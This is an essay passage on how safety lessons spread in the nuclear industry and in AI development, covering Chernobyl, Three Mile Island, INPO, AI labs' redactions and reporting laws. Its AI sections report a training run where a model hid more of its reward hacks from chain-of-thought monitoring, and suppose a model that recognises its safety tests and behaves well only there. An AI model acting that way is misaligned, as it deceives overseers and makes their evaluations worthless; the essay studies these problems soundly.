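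The Leningrad plant belonged to the secretive ministry that ran the weapons program, while the power ministry was to run reactors of the same type at Kursk and Chernobyl. The weapons ministry investigated the accident and refused to let power ministry staff take part or read the findings. A trainee from Chernobyl came to the control room the next day but could not read the shift log, because the director had forbidden staff to share such information with the power ministry. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. On the same day, the government approved the design of two more reactors for Chernobyl, including the one that later exploded.

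The weapons ministry did add control rods and automatic controls, and it required at least 15 rods, or the equivalent in partly inserted ones, to stay in the core. This limit also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work, but according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly distributed.

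Most rods had a graphite section hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 meters of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up. Calculations made after 1986 showed that a shutdown slowed the reaction strongly when about 30 rods were already in the core. With 15, it had only a weak effect for the first six seconds, and with seven, it sped the reaction up for the first eight.

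Specialists had found most of this out before the accident, according to a Soviet commission whose 1991 report the IAEA reprinted:

| Year | Finding or proposal | Situation in April 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Moscow's Kurchatov Institute asks for a faster emergency shutdown system | Rods still take 18 seconds to go in |
| 1977 | Chief designer proposes inserting short rods from below during a shutdown | Most units have not adopted it |
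| 1980 | Design institute reports that fewer rods in the core make the steam effect worse | Operators do not know this |
| 1983 | Startup tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor show that a shutdown can briefly add power | Rods unchanged |

Secrecy does not explain the last row. The chief designer told every RBMK plant about the 1983 discovery and announced a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise. He never imposed the limit, and the plants did not ask what had become of it. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Macleod (2016) writes in *Chernobyl* that Soviet nuclear accidents were secret even from designers. That is too sweeping, because the RBMK's designers knew its faults better than anyone.

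Reports did reach Moscow quickly. When Chernobyl's first reactor made an emergency stop in September 1982, the KGB (1982) in Kiev told Moscow the next day. The following May, a KGB officer in Moscow called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the country's most dangerous. But Samoilov (1983), in *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, was worried about the lack of a protective shell around the reactors and did not mention the control rods. Apparently, the people who understood the rods were not the ones warning the leadership. The operators at Chernobyl still did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

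On 26 April 1986 the Chernobyl operators were about to test a turbine, with the equivalent of only eight rods in the core. The previous day they had run the reactor below the minimum of 15 for more than six hours. At 01:23:40 one of them pressed the shutdown button, and within about five seconds the power had risen many times over.

An account of the Leningrad accident might have persuaded the Chernobyl operators to stop earlier, because it would have shown them what the control-rod limit was for. But the limit would still have been hard to follow, because the computer that counted the rods stood 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. Better rods would have protected the operators whatever they knew. The designers already had the information they needed to build them, and they announced the main improvements less than six weeks after the explosion.

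Secrecy misled foreign specialists too. At a meeting on Chernobyl in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and left out the fault in the control rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) found their account plausible and repeated much of it. When Western analysts could not reproduce the power surge from the Soviet figures, they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987, and INSAG corrected its report in 1992.

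### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Davis-Besse in Ohio and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania both had reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse lost the water supply to a steam generator. The reactor's own cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but failed to close. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The accident at Three Mile Island began almost exactly the same way 18 months later.

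At both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, water was escaping through an open valve, but the reading on the gauge that operators used to judge the water level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water toward it. Operators had learned to fear overfilling, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent of full power, and its crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Three Mile Island was close to full power, its crew took more than two hours to find the valve, and about half the core melted.

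In February 1978 a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Three Mile Island reactor, wrote a memo warning colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions about when they could turn off the emergency cooling. Departments passed the memo around, but the company sent out no instruction in the 13 months before the accident. The type of valve that stuck open in the accident had already done so nine times at the company's reactors, but the company did not tell its customers or stress the problem in its training. In April 1978 an engineer at another power company sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis of the gauge that would later mislead the operators. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer and never passed the concern on.

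NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, a 1979 memo, deals with press reports that these analyses could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident or greatly reduced its effects if operators had received them in time. That is plausible, because operators only needed to keep the cooling on. But a letter to Three Mile Island might have gone unread. Analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and sometimes took months to pass them on. The training department gave one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The plant had not even learned much from its own stuck valve a year before the accident. It had installed a light that showed whether the control system had signaled the valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed.

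None of these failures required secrecy. Nobody at the manufacturer was responsible for turning a worrying event into an instruction, and nobody at the plant was responsible for looking for one. Private companies can also have reasons to keep quiet, though. Macleod has seen chemical companies become less willing to share accounts of accidents, even internally, and blames fear of lawsuits. This is one engineer's experience, but it suggests that legal concerns can restrict information even in an industry with no state secrets.

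### How INPO and WANO work

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO mainly inspects plants and circulates reports of what has gone wrong at them.

An inspection team of about 20 people, some borrowed from other plants, spends roughly two weeks at a site about every two years. The team watches people at work in the control room and during maintenance, and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. It discusses problems with the managers, then sends the chief executive a confidential report and a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Because the inspectors watch the work themselves, they depend less on the plant's own account.

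Plants also report equipment failures and near misses. INPO's specialists pick out those that could happen elsewhere, explain the cause to all members and, in serious cases, recommend specific changes. The next inspection team checks whether the plant has made these changes. Neither Babcock & Wilcox in 1978 nor the chief designer of the RBMK in 1984 had such a check.

Members act on the findings partly because they depend on one another. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the system "communitarian regulation". After 1979 every operator knew that a bad accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO announces the grades at a closed meeting of chief executives, so a poor performer has to face the executives whose companies it puts at risk. The industry's jointly owned insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

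Peer pressure has sometimes been too weak. INPO privately criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC, the government regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. An anonymous reader of a blog by Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, recalls that INPO forced out a couple of chief executives in its early years and could threaten a plant's insurance. Peach Bottom fits the first claim, but the decisive step there came from the NRC, which had the legal power to close the plant.

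Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in 1989. Soviet and Western plants could now inspect one another and exchange reports. At Leningrad, the rules had prevented such exchanges even between two Soviet ministries. WANO has less influence over its members than INPO, because they do not share one insurer or one national regulator. It also missed important hazards. Tokyo Electric was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima plant in 2011, and WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran plants rather than on whether a plant could withstand such a wave. WANO then added emergency preparedness and some design questions to its reviews and held them more often.

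### Does it work, and whom does it protect?

Rees concludes that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations did much to improve American nuclear safety and that self-regulation can be remarkably effective. The record since 1979 is consistent with this. No American power reactor has had another core meltdown, and the average plant's output rose from less than 60 percent of its maximum in 1980 to about 90 percent in the early 2000s, which would have been impossible with frequent breakdowns.

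But every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also tightened its rules in the same years, after Three Mile Island. An online *Book Review* of *Safe Enough?*, a history by the NRC's historian Tom Wellock, attributes much of the gradual improvement to better risk calculations. Those calculations need data on how often equipment fails, so the two explanations may overlap.

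The clearest evidence against INPO comes from Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers there found that corrosion had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. According to Science 2.0's *Fukushima report questions US nuclear safety culture*, about three-eighths of an inch of metal still held back the cooling water. The NRC had let the plant run despite strong signs that it was breaking the rules. INPO had by then been inspecting American plants for two decades, so neither its closed system nor the NRC's public one had stopped the corrosion in time.

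Confidentiality also protects weak operators from public scrutiny, because people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, asked the NRC for INPO reports that the agency had received in confidence. The NRC refused, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the operators had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally publish them. INPO argues that plants would be less frank if their neighbors, competitors and opponents in court could read the results. Macleod's experience of the chemical industry makes that believable.

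This would matter less if the public could get the same information from the regulator, the NRC, which publishes event reports and its own inspection findings. But according to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry resisted intrusive government inspection of management after Three Mile Island, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO's own efforts. INPO's confidential report could therefore be the most thorough assessment of the quality of a plant's management.

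Devanney objects for the opposite reason. He argues that INPO tries to prevent any release of radiation without weighing the cost, and says a plant's INPO dues are about as high as its liability insurance premium. If he is right, a closed group can be too cautious as well as too lenient, and outsiders would have trouble detecting either problem.

### When a closed group learns

The political scientist Scott Sagan is more pessimistic than Rees. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces, he argues that organizations learn poorly from such events because the causes are often unclear, people try to avoid blame, the staff involved give inaccurate reports, and secrecy keeps others from hearing about them. The Leningrad accident fits this description closely. The operator had adjusted the detector signals so that the protection system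 would let him raise the power, and the ministry's investigators had to discover this for themselves.

Sagan and Rees may both be right, because they studied groups with different incentives. A military unit that hid a mistake did not have to let a rival unit inspect it, whereas INPO's members had to let one another inspect their plants and stood to lose money if another member hid something serious.

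The three cases suggest what a closed group needs. Everyone who runs the same equipment has to belong to it, which the split between the two Soviet ministries prevented. Its reports have to explain how a failure happened, since the operators at Chernobyl were given the 15-rod limit without the reason for it. Somebody has to check that members act on the reports, and those who ignore them have to face a penalty. But a plant that expects a penalty for a bad grade has a reason to hide problems, so inspectors need to see the work for themselves.

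The group also needs an outsider who can read its reports and shut down a member's plant. The NRC could do both at Peach Bottom. In the Soviet Union, the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged until 1984 to the weapons ministry, which was responsible for the RBMK's design.

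## What safety knowledge do AI developers keep to themselves, and why?

Companies that train advanced AI models usually publish their conclusions about safety but keep much of the evidence private. They have good reason for secrecy when describing a danger would also show an attacker how to cause harm or a rival how to build a stronger model. They have less reason to keep plain mistakes secret. In October 2026, for example, Google described a training error that a competitor could check for after reading a few sentences, and the description revealed little about how to make a model more capable.

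Reporting laws require AI developers to disclose some safety information, but each company decides whether to publish the rest. This makes them more like Babcock & Wilcox, which never sent its customers the warning about emergency cooling, than like Mayak.

### What developers publish and what they withhold

AI developers gain safety knowledge at each stage of producing a model. They first create the model in training runs, long computations that adjust its internal numbers to improve its output. They then test it, add safeguards against misuse and decide whether to release it.

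| Kind of knowledge | Typically public | Typically private |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty training runs | A few errors and their effects | The training methods involved |
| Dangerous behavior or abilities in unreleased models | Overall judgments of risk, general warnings | Detailed results, and harmful methods that a model has found |
| Test methods | Research papers and some complete tests | Internal tests and staff surveys |
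| Safeguards | Types of protection and some success rates | Details that would help somebody get around them |
| Security breaches | Some investigations | How the company now protects its models |

Outsiders know least about faulty training runs. When a company abandons a run, it releases no product from it, so outsiders can't tell that the run happened or how many such runs there have been.

Companies do publish some information about unreleased models. OpenAI, for example, has a section for "Misalignment Reports and Notices" on the research site where it published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Misalignment means behavior that departs from what the developers intended. But public models alone can give a false picture of progress. In the newsletter analysis *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes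 that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Results from the company's internal models rule that out.

Safeguards get more coverage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on protections added in training, monitoring after launch, action against abusive accounts, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers have a reason to leave out the details, since a precise description of a filter helps people evade it.

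Companies also share few details about their own security. But METR, an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a brief investigation of how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### A training error that Google disclosed

Developers improve a model partly by having it attempt tasks, scoring the results automatically, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behavior more common. The scoring is imperfect, so a model asked to fix a program might change the program's tests so that they pass, earning the score without fixing the program. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers check it for signs of hacking.

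*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), written for Google, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it, and training reinforces either behavior.

In the forum posts collected as *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's longer safety report. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

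These percentages measure different things, so they are easier to compare as numbers of hacks. If the hacks themselves also increased by 26 percent, every 1,000 at the start would have changed as follows:

| Hacks | Start of run | End of run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |

Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only a tenth. Hacking words fell much more, which suggests that the model also described the hacks it still mentioned more briefly or vaguely. The calculation is rough because the 26 percent refers to signs of hacking, which may not have grown at the same rate as hacking itself. But anyone who tracked only the words would have thought hacking was decreasing when it was increasing, much as the false log at Mayak in 1960 made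 an overloaded batch look acceptable.

Google also had evidence that the penalty was the cause. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the frequency of hacking words stayed about the same throughout. The faulty run did not contribute to any production model. It was also small, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in a large run. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

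Another developer can use this lesson at once by checking whether its own scoring has access to the reasoning, and by not treating a drop in admissions as proof of better behavior. Ensuring the error cannot happen again is harder, because it requires knowing how the penalty reached the reasoning. That depends on the company's training software, which companies have commercial reasons to keep private.

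A developer can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor without making a mistake. OpenAI found that better basic training and some design changes let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor for this reason as they grow more capable.

In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) traces news of the technique behind this change, called recurrent depth, to a report in The Information, a technology publication. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist and people on the other side of the argument had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. People who agree that developers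 should report such changes can evidently still disagree about whether a particular model has them.

### Evidence that Anthropic withheld

AI models now do part of the work of developing new ones. How much this speeds up progress matters for safety, because faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix problems in each model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR study the question inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, METR interviewed staff and saw figures on training and computing power, test scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

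In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. The company's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, and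 it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than they would learn from an ordinary company report. But they have to rely on METR's judgment of the redacted evidence. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together, so a second team could have reached a different conclusion.

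Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how a public summary can be literally true and still give readers the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The public version described the speedup of research as "not yet by a factor of 2," which would fit 1.2 as well as 1.97. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

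The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR had found more basic faults in an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The report cited a staff survey with too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed with the claim, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

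That report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and the survey, none of which the public could examine.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with Mythos Preview, a model much more capable than its predecessors. The company attributed the jump to human researchers rather than AI, and said it had interviewed the people involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly." To prove that people had made the advance, Anthropic would have had to explain it, and a competitor could then have copied it.

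Withholding such evidence does harm even when the company's conclusions are honest. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, though they all study the subject professionally. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been warning of fast progress for some time. Missing evidence may therefore explain only part of the experts' surprise, and some of them may not have believed the warnings.

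Google's October report, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Google may be using AI less effectively than Anthropic, or the two assessments may measure different things. Outsiders will struggle to find out while Anthropic keeps most of its key evidence secret.

### The cryptography findings

Secrecy is easiest to justify when publication would help attackers immediately but defenders would need time to respond. Much of the encryption on the internet, for example, relies on very hard mathematical problems. A faster way to solve one of them weakens every system that relies on it, and organizations may need years to replace those systems.

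On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named any algorithm, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

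Anthropic does publish this kind of research when the danger is smaller. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes two attacks that the company released in July 2026, both found by Mythos, which was then unreleased. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other was on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. Neither result exposed a system that the public depends on. In November, the company took a middle course with separate results on lattice cryptography. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that it first shared them privately and has since published them.

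Defenders can also act on the December statement without knowing what the weakness is. The US government had already called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect them. An organization that switches is protected whichever older algorithm is weak. It does not have to keep following an unexplained rule under pressure, as the Chernobyl operators had to with their control-rod limit.

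Without the names of the affected encryption methods, it is harder to decide what to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) gives the example of Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorized a payment. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether the weaknesses affect it. Official warnings were also hard to interpret. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

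Rumors spread before the companies spoke. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz, writing as Zvi (2026), thinks much of the early talk came from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were holding back major discoveries. The rumors of secret findings turned out to be true, but claims that somebody had "cracked" encryption were exaggerated. Knodel thinks the rumors caused needless alarm, but argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. An earlier announcement might have calmed people, or it might have led more researchers and attackers to look for the weakness before anyone was ready.

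How long secrecy helps depends on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States also do such research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy therefore probably gives defenders only a limited time, and it helps only if they act during that time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

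The Rupture Brief objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the only ones who know where the internet's cryptography fails. The objection is serious even if it was right to keep the methods secret, because other governments, and companies elsewhere that run affected systems, have to trust a judgment they had no part in. The December statement at least tells them that a weakness exists and how to avoid it.

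### Copying, competition and lawsuits

Developers also worry that rivals will copy their models. In distillation, a company trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one to gain some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. A model's written reasoning is especially valuable for this. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarizes an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it.

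OpenAI has therefore made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. In its own tests, attempts to recover protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. The company has a commercial motive, but it is also concerned that copying could spread abilities useful for hacking, and a copied model might not have the original's safeguards.

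O'Shei objects that customers need the reasoning too, because it often contains the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. Hiding it could let a faulty process run longer before anyone notices. Customers and independent researchers lose this warning, though OpenAI can still monitor the reasoning. Whether hiding it is worthwhile depends on how well OpenAI monitors it on customers' behalf, which they cannot easily check.

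Competition can give developers a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one. It can spend some of that time on extra testing without losing its lead. If it publishes everything it knows about training, the lead shrinks, and each week of testing uses up a larger share of what remains. Openness about methods could then make the whole industry less safe, even if each publication is useful. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence fits this argument.

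This argument for secrecy also fits ordinary self-interest, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart, because a company that wanted only to protect its profits would redact the same pages and could give the same explanation. The argument also assumes that the company in the lead is the careful one and will use its extra time on safety, but a careless leader could keep its methods secret just as easily.

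Fear of lawsuits is another reason for silence. A frank account of a faulty training run could help someone who later sues the company over harm the model caused. INPO's argument for confidentiality also applies, since staff may write less candidly about a failure if they expect strangers to read the report. But fear of lawsuits can also keep a company from telling its own engineers what went wrong, as Macleod found in the chemical industry. Secrecy then protects the company's legal position at the expense of safety.

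### What disclosure adds

Published knowledge lets people find problems that a developer has missed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model that is good at this might be able to leave out signs of misbehavior, so OpenAI found the generally low scores reassuring. Cheng later pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models, a possible weakness that nobody knew about when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

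If developers train their models on a published test's questions, high scores stop meaning much. That is a fair reason to keep some questions private, but a weaker reason to keep the idea behind the test private, since others can use the idea to write new questions.

Cryptographers have long relied on outside scrutiny. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise say in their joint statement that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. By that standard, a company that lets nobody else examine its safeguards gives outsiders little reason to trust them.

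How much a disclosure helps other developers depends on whether they can use the safety lesson without learning the sensitive details behind it. Google could warn of the misplaced penalty without describing how it builds its best models. Anthropic and OpenAI could recommend new encryption without revealing how to break the old kind. METR's evidence was harder to separate from sensitive details, because the figures on how fast Anthropic was improving its models might also have shown competitors how to do it.

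More people could check such evidence without its being published. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's report but accepts them as a condition of having it at all. He supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Legislators could then question the company about the redacted evidence, but they would have to keep it secret to prevent competitors from learning it.

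## How could safety lessons pass between rival or classified AI developers?

AI developers can already warn one another about a training error, but no law requires them to. The reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union mainly cover serious harm, and the reports go to officials, not to other developers. A company that catches its mistake before it causes serious harm can therefore keep it to itself. Government classification would also block most of the ways developers could voluntarily share lessons, though an official with access to the secrets could often remove them from a report and release the lesson.

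### One training error and eight channels

Suppose a developer's staff are already using an unreleased model when an engineer discovers that transcripts of the company's safety tests were accidentally included in its training data. The model had learned to recognize the tests and behave well in them, so its excellent scores were not evidence that it was safe. The company removes the transcripts and retrains the model before it does any harm.

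The lesson is that developers should search their training data for their own safety tests and distrust good results on any test the model may have seen. Other developers could act on this immediately, especially if they used the same published tests or bought data from the same supplier. The table estimates how widely the news would spread under the rules of December 2026, plus the New York law that takes effect in January.

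| Channel | Who would learn of the error | In what detail | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone | As much as the company chose | Weeks, months or never |
| A rival's tests of the model | The rival | Odd behavior without its cause | After release, if at all |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | As much as the company chose | Possibly days |
| Government AI institute | Its testers | As much as the company told them | Possibly before release |
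| Outside auditor | The auditor and a board committee | Potentially everything | No fixed date |
| California's SB 53 | The state emergency office, perhaps | A line in a summary of risks | Up to about three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably nobody | None | Never |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office, if it asked | Potentially a lot | No fixed date |

### What developers can do voluntarily

A company can reach the most people by publishing its mistake, as Google did with its misplaced penalty. But this company would find its leaked tests more embarrassing to admit than Google's error, because it had been relying on worthless safety results for a model its staff were using.

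Developers can also test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Each company could see how the other's models behaved but not how the other had trained them. Such testing is good at finding faults that a developer has missed. A rival using new tests might notice, for example, that a model behaves worse in them than in familiar ones. But the rival would learn little about faults that the developer had already fixed by retraining the model.

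The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's own body for sharing this kind of information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities. A warning could reach the other members within days. But the leaked tests do not clearly fit any of these categories, so the company could reasonably decide the agreement did not apply. Unlike INPO, the Forum does not send inspectors to check whether members have acted on a warning.

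Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test advanced models from several companies, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements. If two companies had made the same mistake, these testers might be the first to notice. But they depend on the companies' cooperation, so they have a strong reason to keep what the companies show them confidential.

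### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 is based on the "trust but verify" principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks their claims. In March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that aligned the state's RAISE Act with SB 53, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

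| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
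| What other developers see | Anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 | Yearly public reports from a new state office | No routine publication |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of incident that developers must report: tampering with a model that causes serious harm, an actual catastrophe, a loss of control that injures people, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The behavior in the leaked tests comes closest to the last kind, because the model behaved well only when it recognized a test. But the law covers such deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company's lawyers could argue that deception caught before release did not meet that standard.

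Another developer would not learn much from a report anyway. According to the law's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Engineers would need to know how the transcripts got into the data and how somebody noticed. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the emergency office or the state attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Other developers are not on that list, and they cannot request a copy because the bill the California Legislature passed exempts the reports from the state's public records law.

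The error is more likely to appear in another document. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains that every three months, large developers must send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A broken safety test undermines such an assessment, so an honest developer should mention it in the summary. The office would then have a confidential line or two about the error, but no duty to turn it into advice for anyone else.

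SB 53 also requires developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model. These documents could reveal some errors, but only if companies comply. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

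New York's reporting deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but a shorter deadline does not help if the law does not cover the error. The state could still require more, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write detailed rules. The law firm Davis Polk says the department may also accept federal rules in place of its own for incident reporting, so a weak federal standard could lead to less reporting.

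The European rules come closer to requiring developers to report what they learned. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes an article that requires developers to report serious incidents along with "possible corrective measures." The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But an incident counts as serious only if it leads to death, serious damage, a breach of fundamental rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and the leaked tests led to none of these.

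The EU AI Office can learn about smaller errors by asking companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office has been able to demand documents since August. It can also evaluate models and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, though the unit responsible had only 36 people when it gained these powers, according to The Next Web. The EU AI Act Newsletter describes technical discussions with companies as the office's main tool so far.

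In those discussions, officials can warn one company about another's mistake without saying who made it. For example, an official who learned of the leaked tests at one company could ask the next one how it keeps safety tests out of its training data. This depends on the official recognizing that the error could happen elsewhere, which is a lot to ask of 36 people. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

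### How news of the Hugging Face hack spread

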